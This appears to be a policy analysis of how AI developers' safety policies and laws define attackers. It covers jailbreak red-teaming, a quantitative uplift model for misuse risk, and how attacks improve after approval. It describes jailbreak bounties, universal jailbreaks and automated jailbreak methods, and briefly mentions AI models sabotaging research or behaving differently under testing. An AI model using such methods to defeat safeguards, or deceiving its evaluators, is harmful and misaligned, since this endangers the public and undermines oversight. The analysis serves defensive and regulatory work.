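The same policy describes the misuser far more vaguely. Red teams had to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Anthropic deliberately left out the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how quickly the company notices and fixes a jailbreak. This is true, but the omissions mean that two testers could follow the policy faithfully and test against very different attackers.

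Anthropic planned a fourth level for more dangerous models. In 2025, the company's policy required at least security against theft by "state-level adversaries" for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic broadened an exclusion in a footnote. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

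The footnote calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. An office manager who could request an hour on such a system would therefore be sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in another department who couldn't would be basic. The standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

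Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that would trigger the standard. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It thought the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it worried mainly that the model itself would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

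The first reason is persuasive about how likely each attack is. Members of the public got past every question in Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration within a week, whereas nobody was known to have stolen the weights. The reason is less persuasive about the consequences, because an employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and the company could not patch that as it can a jailbreak.

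The exclusion also makes ASL-3 different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. SL3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders with considerable access. A developer could meet Anthropic's standard by stopping only the syndicates and the employees without access.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the corporate espionage teams on Anthropic's list of attackers must include those at the companies whose computers run its models. Anthropic's weights are at most as secure as those companies' systems. Anthropic seems unlikely to withstand a team with that much control over the hardware, so it is probably breaking its own policy.

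Anthropic replied that people at those companies with authorised access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders, so the standard excludes them. The standard still covers people with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and Anthropic considers itself well protected against them. Critics responded that most readers take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

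Both readings are possible, and the choice between them may decide whether hundreds of people at other companies count as attackers. The policy requires Anthropic to document how it meets the standard in a partner's facilities, which suggests Anthropic did not mean to ignore partners. A licence condition could avoid the dispute by stating whose employees count as insiders and what access they have.

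### Three tiers of attacker in version 3.4

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, so it separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

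The rewrite also changed how Anthropic defines the protection future models will need. Earlier versions listed controls, which the company came to consider too rigid. The new version calls for a strong argument from developers that neither using the model nor stealing it would make certain people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, divides human attackers into three tiers.

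| What the model could do | Attackers the argument must cover | Recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Safeguards that are hard to get round reliably and for long, and precautions against opportunistic theft | Protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures |
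| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The same kinds of measures to a higher standard, with security probably close to RAND's SL4 | ASL-3 protections applied to more kinds of use |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states, and insiders with the highest access | Security probably close to SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive | Ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and stronger red teaming |

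These tiers improve on the 2024 list in two ways. Each tier covers both misuse and theft, so a developer can't satisfy it by defending against only one. The insiders excluded in 2025 are also included again at the third tier, where the argument must cover malicious employees with the highest level of access.

The descriptions are still short. Anthropic gives the second attacker a rough budget ("millions of dollars") and some skill in the harmful field (the PhDs), but does not say how long the team works, how many accounts it has, or whether anyone in it knows how to jailbreak a model.

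For the second tier, Anthropic names a stronger attacker than its planned protections seem designed to stop. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced teams could not reliably get past, and security close to SL4. But its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed for weaker attackers. A regulator who read only the attacker column would think Anthropic had promised more than it has.

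The mismatch in the third tier is different, because SL4 may be too weak for some of the attackers in the same row of the table. RAND meant SL4 for standard state operations, not for a leading state's top priorities, and stealing a model that could automate AI research might well be such a priority. Anthropic presumably knows this, since it plans research into security against "the world's best-resourced attackers".

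For the second and third tiers, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible regime that enforces these recommendations. At the third tier, those who are bound by such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The definition of the attacker therefore depends partly on politics, since a foreign government's spies would drop out of it if their government joined such a regime, even if they were as skilled as before. The design basis threat, by contrast, depends on what attackers can do, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's rule makes sense if the only worry is that a thief would use the model carelessly, but a government can follow safety rules and still want a rival's weights for military reasons.

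Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for the first tier continuously, but says that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". This caveat applies to the weakest attackers in the policy. A regulator would have to decide whether such an expectation is enough for a licence.

Anthropic has tried to prepare for stronger attackers. In February it set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on October 6 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The company hopes such methods will keep it ahead of even state-sponsored teams. That is probably much harder than matching a few hundred bounty hunters, since a state can pay specialists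 to work full time for years.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is, since a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. The policy partly addresses this by providing for outside reviewers, but it requires them only in limited cases, such as when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out too much for outsiders to judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

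### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies in an older edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025. Meta has since replaced its listed framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*. The following table compares how these policies treat chemical and biological weapons and the theft of model weights.

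| Policy | People the model might help | Thieves the security must stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Novices" with basic relevant training, then experts seeking a new kind of threat | Left to the company's own threat modelling |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | People with low to medium resources | Those covered by RAND's SL2, rising to SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research |
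| Meta, version 2 | Small groups with low or moderate skill, then well-resourced experts | No class of thief in its risk thresholds, only "heightened access controls" |

All three say more about the people a model might help than about the people its safeguards must resist. Google DeepMind comes closest to defining who might steal a model, because it uses RAND's security levels. But for a model that helps people make weapons, it recommends only SL2, which does not cover insiders. In 2025, Anthropic's standard for a similar model covered organised crime and at least some employees.

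Meta considers both state and non-state attackers and separates those with high skill from those with low skill. It counts an outcome as a catastrophic risk only if AI makes it newly possible, for example for a given kind of attacker or at a given cost. Whether Meta judges a model dangerous therefore depends partly on who the attacker is. Help that would not meet the test for an expert who could already do the task cheaply might meet it for a novice.

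For hacking, Meta mostly describes how much work its model would save an attacker rather than who the attacker is. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software in much less time or at much lower cost than a team of human experts, who would need at least a month to find them. Product certifiers also measure effort when they score attack potential, but they measure how much an attacker needs to break the product, whereas Meta measures how much its model removes.

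If a model reaches the "high" risk threshold, Meta promises heightened access controls to prevent tampering with the weights or their theft. Oddly, if a model reaches the more dangerous "critical" threshold, Meta promises this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, may not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. Meta also limits the danger by committing to continue developing a critical model only if the catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. But Meta makes that decision itself, and the framework does not specify how capable a thief it should assume.

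### Laws that leave the choice to the developer

According to GovAI, company policies have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The three sets of rules have also inherited the policies' lack of detail about the attacker.

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a reference adversary. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. A July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires each to set a "security goal" that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

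The code therefore requires every signatory to name an attacker, but lets the signatory decide how strong that attacker is. One company could assume a thief with $10,000 and another a thief with $1 million. The code does not distinguish basic from sophisticated insiders, so it is unclear whether a goal with Anthropic's 2025 exclusion would satisfy it. The security commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

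For misuse, the same code requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. It does not specify who uses these methods or for how long.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers everyone from a careless employee to a foreign intelligence service, so it does not limit who the attacker could be. The law defines a catastrophe in more detail, for instance as an incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it does not specify how much effort it should take to get that help.

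Under Californian law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company's description of the attacker some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the description vague. A promise of "appropriate security" is harder to prove broken than a promise to stop a crime syndicate with a $1 million budget. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the attackers in the policy are not necessarily the ones it must stop under that law.

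New York's legislature went slightly further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill called for reasonable protection against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", but did not specify how sophisticated. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which leaves the description to the developer.

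Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so nobody has to confirm that the attacker the developer chose was strong enough. The developer's freedom to choose might matter less if a regulator could reject a weak choice.

### Licensing proposals

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose AI models. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The senators' short framework did not define the attacker that safeguards should withstand in those tests.

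The American government came close to making such a decision in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Weak safeguards seem to have prompted this, since the government acted after Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to reveal software flaws. But it was not applying a published standard for how well safeguards must resist jailbreaks, and President Trump's voluntary testing scheme from the same month had no published description of an attacker.

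Without a description of the attacker, it is hard to say what the Amazon demonstration proved. Fable 5 failed if it was supposed to withstand professional researchers at one of the world's largest technology companies, but if the expected attackers were amateurs, the demonstration showed little until somebody worked out how easily an amateur could copy it. Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce the same result, which raises the question of whether a regulator should count help that an attacker could get elsewhere. Such help doesn't count under Anthropic's own policy, where the test is whether the model makes people significantly more dangerous.

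Export controls are also an awkward tool for this purpose. They generally restrict who may receive a technology by nationality and destination, but the risk of a jailbreak depends on the user's skill, money and persistence, whatever their nationality.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legislation that would let the government stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company, give a government agency the details on request, and test their defences regularly. The proposal mentions "well-resourced state actors" among those who want the model weights. Mentioning them does not amount to requiring developers to stop them, which few experts think companies can do alone.

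Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out compulsory testing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the licence in this part of the outline is for testers rather than models.

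Another part of Amodei's proposal would work much like a licence for the model, blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Whoever applied this rule would have to decide which improvements correspond to which capabilities. Johnson reports that Amodei would give a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the power to decide when a pause is warranted.

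That body could start from the three tiers in Anthropic's policy. A model that helps amateurs make known weapons would have to withstand small teams, and one that could replace rare experts would have to withstand a team with millions of dollars. But the body would first have to add details the tiers leave out, such as the attacker's time, accounts and skill at jailbreaking. Otherwise each licensed tester would make its own assumptions about them, and a developer could look for the tester whose assumptions suited it best.

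Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which he said "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson). The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, attributes to work on weight security and on making the model behave as intended.

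The pause shows that a company can hold a model back because its safeguards would fail to stop a particular kind of attacker. The pause applies to general release, so that attacker is presumably someone with an ordinary account rather than a vetted customer. Anthropic was evidently applying a stricter standard than its published policy, which requires filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The stricter standard binds only Anthropic, so another developer with equally good filters could have released its model on the same day.

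### Who should choose the attacker

Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries try to use the same standards of evidence, so that they don't compete by lowering them. Third-party review would stop developers from judging their own arguments, but they could still choose a weak attacker and argue convincingly that their safeguards would stop it.

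The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this by writing a single description of the attacker itself for all comparable plants. An AI regulator could likewise define a single attacker for all models that reach a given level of danger, then let developers choose their own safeguards. Developers change the definition often when it is left to them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes did not concern attackers, but the footnote of May 2025 shows that a small edit can remove a lot from the definition.

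A regulator would need different help to define each kind of attacker. Governments know most about theft by states, and a developer would have to guess at what such a thief can do, because many of the operations that RAND's experts described have never become public. Developers hold most of the evidence about misuse, including logs of failed jailbreaks, records of banned accounts and the results of bounties. They also have the strongest interest in assuming a weak attacker, so the regulator would need to see those records itself before deciding how many accounts and hours and how much skill to assume.

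## How is a described attacker turned into evidence that safeguards suffice?

Describing an attacker does not show that a model's safeguards would stop them. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute proposed five steps for a developer to follow.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers away from the model, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.
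3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that once passed.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute would like outsiders to review this justification, and sees value in publishing a redacted version.

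A developer who follows the steps still cannot tell whether filters that resist attack for 40 hours are strong or weak. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped to write, as one possible answer to this problem.

### A safety case for one kind of novice

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that wants to show that its AI assistant keeps added risk below a set threshold. Its argument has three parts. First, experts judge from capability tests that the model could push risk above the threshold only by helping novices make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Second, the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk from these novices below the threshold. Third, the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

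Each novice has less than $30,000. An attempt by definition takes more than two weeks, so the calculation leaves out anyone who could succeed in two weeks or less.

A red team stands in for the novices. Its members receive a set of requests like those a novice would need to make, and try to get useful answers. They may reword a request, split it up, or combine parts of answers from several conversations. A grader compares each submission with an unprotected model's answer and scores it from 0 to 1. When the score is high enough, the member moves on to another request. Members can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice needs answers in roughly the order the project requires.

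The result is a curve for each red team member, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer measures the time lost to bans separately and adds it to the curve. For example, if the developer would have banned a member four times before their 20th answer, and replacing an account takes three days, the curve would reach 20 answers 12 days later. Experts adjust the result for illegal ways of getting accounts, which the red team can't use.

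Daily retraining of the defences further complicates the test. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get all the test requests answered in an afternoon, before the developer could respond. Experts judge that a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because other work would take up the rest of the day. The developer therefore retrains its defences during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

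### Turning lost time into added risk

Clymer and colleagues' "uplift model" treats safeguards as a way of wasting the attacker's time. The longer a project takes, the more people give up before finishing it. The calculation uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how long people persist, as a probability density over time t.
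- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that someone who spends time t succeeds with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one, and with a protected one.

The yearly risk without the assistant, the risk with the protected assistant, and the difference between them are

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. In words, the developer takes the chance of success for each length of attempt, weights it by how common that length is, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the damage each success would do. U is the risk that releasing the protected model adds.

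The first equation above corrects an error in the published version, which has p_pre where the paper's definitions require p_none. The published version therefore calculates the risk without AI from the success rate of people who have an unprotected model.

Experts estimate p_none and p_pre. The developer then works out p_post from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all r requests. For example, a novice who makes three requests a day reaches 540 after 180 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 180 days, a novice with the protected model has the same chance of success after 360 days as one with the unprotected model after 180.

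### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten people a year attempt a project that takes six months. Of these, 40% would persist for at least six months and 10% for at least twelve. Someone who finishes has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with it.

| Situation | Attempts finished per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
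| Unprotected assistant | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

The unprotected model adds 0.16 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.01. If each success killed an average of 100,000 people, the unprotected model would add 16,000 expected deaths a year and the protected one 1,000. For the protected model, the uncorrected equation would subtract 0.20 instead of 0.04 and give −0.15, which would mean that releasing the model prevented attacks.

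The example replaces gradual curves with a single deadline. In the full model, the chance of success can rise throughout an attempt, attackers can give up at any point, and some lose more time than others. The result is sensitive to these details, as the following variations on the third row show.

| Change to the example | Expected successes with safeguards | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.01 |
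| 30% persist for twelve months instead of 10% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The model attracts ten more attempts of the same kind | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Half the attackers lose no time and half lose twelve months | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| People who would not persist for twelve months work without the model | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When half the attackers are not delayed at all, the average delay is still six months, but the risk doubles because that half finish as if there were no safeguards. The slow half need eighteen months, and nobody in the example persists that long. A developer that reported only its red team's average time would miss this increase in risk.

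Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model and only take longer. The last change lets novices ignore the model instead. Three of the ten people would persist for six months but not for twelve, so they would do better to work without the model, finish in six months and accept a 1% chance of success. This adds 0.03 expected successes. Without this option, the calculation can give absurd results. For example, if only 6% persisted for twelve months, the protected model would appear to lead to fewer expected successes (0.03) than no model at all.

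### How well the red team represents the novice

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be at least as capable as the novices, so that the time it takes to evade the safeguards underestimates the time novices would need. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors may not own shares in the company. Members of the public can also take part, but earn money only for the requests they fulfil. The red team has at least as much money, access and information as a novice, and can consult other AI models or buy jailbreaks.

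These rules deal well with poor motivation, but the safety case claims only that red teamers are more competent on average than novices. Much of the risk may come from an unusually able novice. Bengio and colleagues also point out that results can depend heavily on a red team's members and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Two red teams that fit the same description of the attacker could therefore produce different curves.

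The available tests also cover far fewer requests than a real project would need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the four people who got through all eight questions in its February 2025 public test each took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers. Suppose a novice needs 50, the first eight take 50 hours in total, and each of the other 42 takes three hours. Getting all of them would take 176 hours, or about a month of full-time work, so the project in the invented example would take seven months instead of six. If the share of people who persist falls evenly from 40% at six months to 10% at twelve, 35% would persist for seven months. The expected number of successes would then be 0.175, only slightly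 better than the 0.20 for an unprotected model.

Filters that take skilled people 50 hours to defeat may therefore do little by themselves to delay a project that lasts months. Most of the delay would have to come from bans, rapid fixes and the novice's lack of skill. Jailbroken answers also tend to be worse than those from a model without safeguards. On one question they averaged 6.0 points, compared with 9.6, although participants usually moved on as soon as they had a passing score. Anthropic adds that it tested earlier filters, and that the ones it deployed are smaller, had to block fewer harmless requests and might be easier to defeat.

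Even the hours are uncertain, because participants in the later bounties that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported their own development time. Any error in these reports carries over into E(r). Timm and colleagues instead estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, with a statistical lower bound for models where they found none. Dollar costs are easier to check than self-reported hours, but an expert would not search at random.

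Relying on the red team's results also means assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues argue that models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They were judging the models of early 2025, so a developer would need to argue this again for each more capable model.

### Choosing the requests

Even an excellent red team can test the wrong requests. Clymer and colleagues want the test requests to cover every stage of an attacker's project, in the proportions a real attacker would use. They would hide these requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise train the filters to block these requests and little else.

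Some requests are too dangerous to show a red team. The developer can use safer substitutes, but must then show that its safeguards block the real requests at least as strongly as the substitutes. Anthropic warns that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so a test may overestimate the protection if an attacker's questions are easier to jailbreak than those tested. Anthropic's ongoing bounty uses only eight questions, all on biology.

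An attacker may not need to ask anything that looks harmful. Red teamers can try innocent wording, but they are still trying to get the model to fulfil requests that somebody wrote in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether someone could get substantial help by asking about seemingly harmless topics, and judged it unlikely because of how it designed its filters. A red team with a fixed set of requests would provide little evidence about whether that judgment is right. It would be better to give some testers a harmless project about as difficult as the attacker's and let them decide what to ask.

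### Guessing what people will do

The red team measures only E(r). Experts have to estimate how many people make an attempt, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed.

A trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gives a rare chance to check estimates of success. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models, including models without their biological safeguards. All three main tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

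Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Median forecast with internet only | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

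The typical forecaster overestimated success with AI about fivefold, and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small. These errors would make a safety case too cautious. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. A developer therefore can't rely on experts to always overestimate an attacker's success.

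Other test results are even harder to turn into a chance of success. Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. The company says it is hard to estimate from such results how much a model would help someone over months.

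Persistence may be the weakest estimate, because nobody can run a trial on how long terrorists keep trying. Attempts are rare, and most people who give up are presumably never noticed. In the invented example, raising the share who persist for twelve months from 10% to 30% multiplies the added risk by eleven, so this guess can affect the estimated risk more than anything the red team measures.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar model of lone attackers but lets AI increase how many try. The share of people with a science degree who try each year doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%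 without further safeguards. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but this is weak confirmation because they were reviewing Righetti's estimates rather than making their own independently.

Extra attackers may succeed less often than existing ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates harm from hacking, uses a separate success rate for additional attempts. It assumes that AI draws less skilled people towards very difficult targets, where most of them fail. Twice as many attempts would then produce fewer than twice as many successes.

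The assumption that attempts are independent matters less for the average number of successful attacks than for how they cluster. An average of 0.05 successes a year could mean one every 20 years, or four in one year every 80 years if a jailbreak spreads among attackers. In the uplift model, these are equally bad if each success does the same damage, but emergency services might not cope with four at once. Sharing jailbreaks also raises the average, because it saves later attackers time.

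### Harms that need only a few answers

A delay of a few hours per answer can matter to someone who needs hundreds of answers, but not to someone who needs three. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when a small number of requests can cause serious harm. Skilled hackers can often cause such harm with only a few requests.

Hacking also offers many routes to harm, so a list of requests can't cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help even with these, they probably can't get it with more obviously harmful ones. The developer would have to support that inference with evidence or expert judgement.

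Even a biological project might need less help than the safety case assumes. Anthropic raises the possibility that a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out over months without AI. It thinks sustained help is far more likely to matter, but says it is not confident, and it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. If that judgement is wrong, the hours between a red team's first answer and its fiftieth are a poor measure of the risk.

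### When a new jailbreak appears

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release and gives red teamers months to search for weaknesses. If test results indicate that the risk will exceed the threshold, then within one month the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

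To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated many deployments in which novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold. It took that long because attackers still have work to do after getting the jailbreak. In the invented example, someone who has spent six months on a project slowed by the safeguards has made three months' progress, and the jailbreak cuts the remaining time from six months to three.

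The month begins when the developer's tests detect the problem, not when attackers find the jailbreak. If a group of attackers kept the jailbreak secret for more than two months, the developer could respond on schedule and still be too late. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model, although a widely publicised one might well attract more. The authors call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long if someone with a jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days.

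Anthropic's experience suggests that some fixes can be made within a month, but not all. In 2025 the company expected to adjust its filters within one to ten days in many cases, but allowed weeks to months for attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. However, fixing the jailbreaks that testers found privately took longer than it had hoped. A developer in that position could keep to the one-month rule only by restricting access, which would drive away customers.

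The safety case also assumes that nobody switches the safeguards off. Clymer and colleagues support this by saying that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, but the developer can also leave them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. No red team attacking the protected model would have discovered this, so a regulator would also need records showing where the filters run.

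### Whether to use numbers at all

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They address the uncertainty by choosing cautious values, but admit that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

In the same month, Anthropic argued that nobody can yet put a well-founded number on the risk that AI helps someone use a weapon of mass destruction. It instead concluded that it had placed "significant obstacles" in the likeliest paths to harm. This avoids false precision but makes the conclusion hard to test. A safeguard that adds one month to a project and one that adds six could both count as significant obstacles, although in the invented example the first leaves 0.175 successes a year and the second leaves 0.05.

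Some later work also estimates risk numerically but leaves out the safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance that an attack succeeds with AI by the chance that it succeeds without AI, and assumes that attackers can get access to the AI. In the invented example, this ratio is 5 whether ten or ten thousand people try. Such estimates could help a developer calculate p_pre, but the developer would still need a red team to find out how much time the safeguards add.

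*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers who study safety in established industries, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have written, even those that borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It mainly addresses arguments about whether an AI system is itself aligned, so it does not refute Clymer and colleagues' argument about misuse. But Clymer and colleagues cite expert assessment for at least six of their claims without saying how the developer should choose the experts or handle disagreement among them. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. By choosing experts from one end of that range rather than the other, a developer could change its risk estimate by a factor of 200, so a regulator should choose the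 experts itself or at least see every estimate they gave.

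## How fast do attacks improve after safeguards are approved?

A red team measures how long an attack takes on the day of the test, but a licence may last for years. By the time it expires, almost every number in Clymer and colleagues' risk calculation may have changed. An approval can go out of date in five ways.

| Change after approval | Effect on the estimate of risk |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents a new attack method | The delay that safeguards cause can vanish overnight |
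| A known method becomes cheaper | More people can afford it |
| A method spreads to less skilled people | Novices lose less time than the red team's results suggested |
| More people try | The number of attempts per year rises |
| New tools make the model more useful to attackers | Those who get past the safeguards are more likely to succeed |

These changes need different remedies. A developer can block a new jailbreak, but no filter will stop more people from trying.

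### Evidence for each change

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a new method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Passing a test by human attackers that January would have shown little about how a developer's safeguards would fare against this method.

Attacks can also come to need less computing while the model stays the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model. With the best scaffold, the model could solve a quarter of a set of hacking tasks after processing about 13% as much text as before, so the computing needed fell by a factor of almost eight. The reduction could be quite different for jailbreaking.

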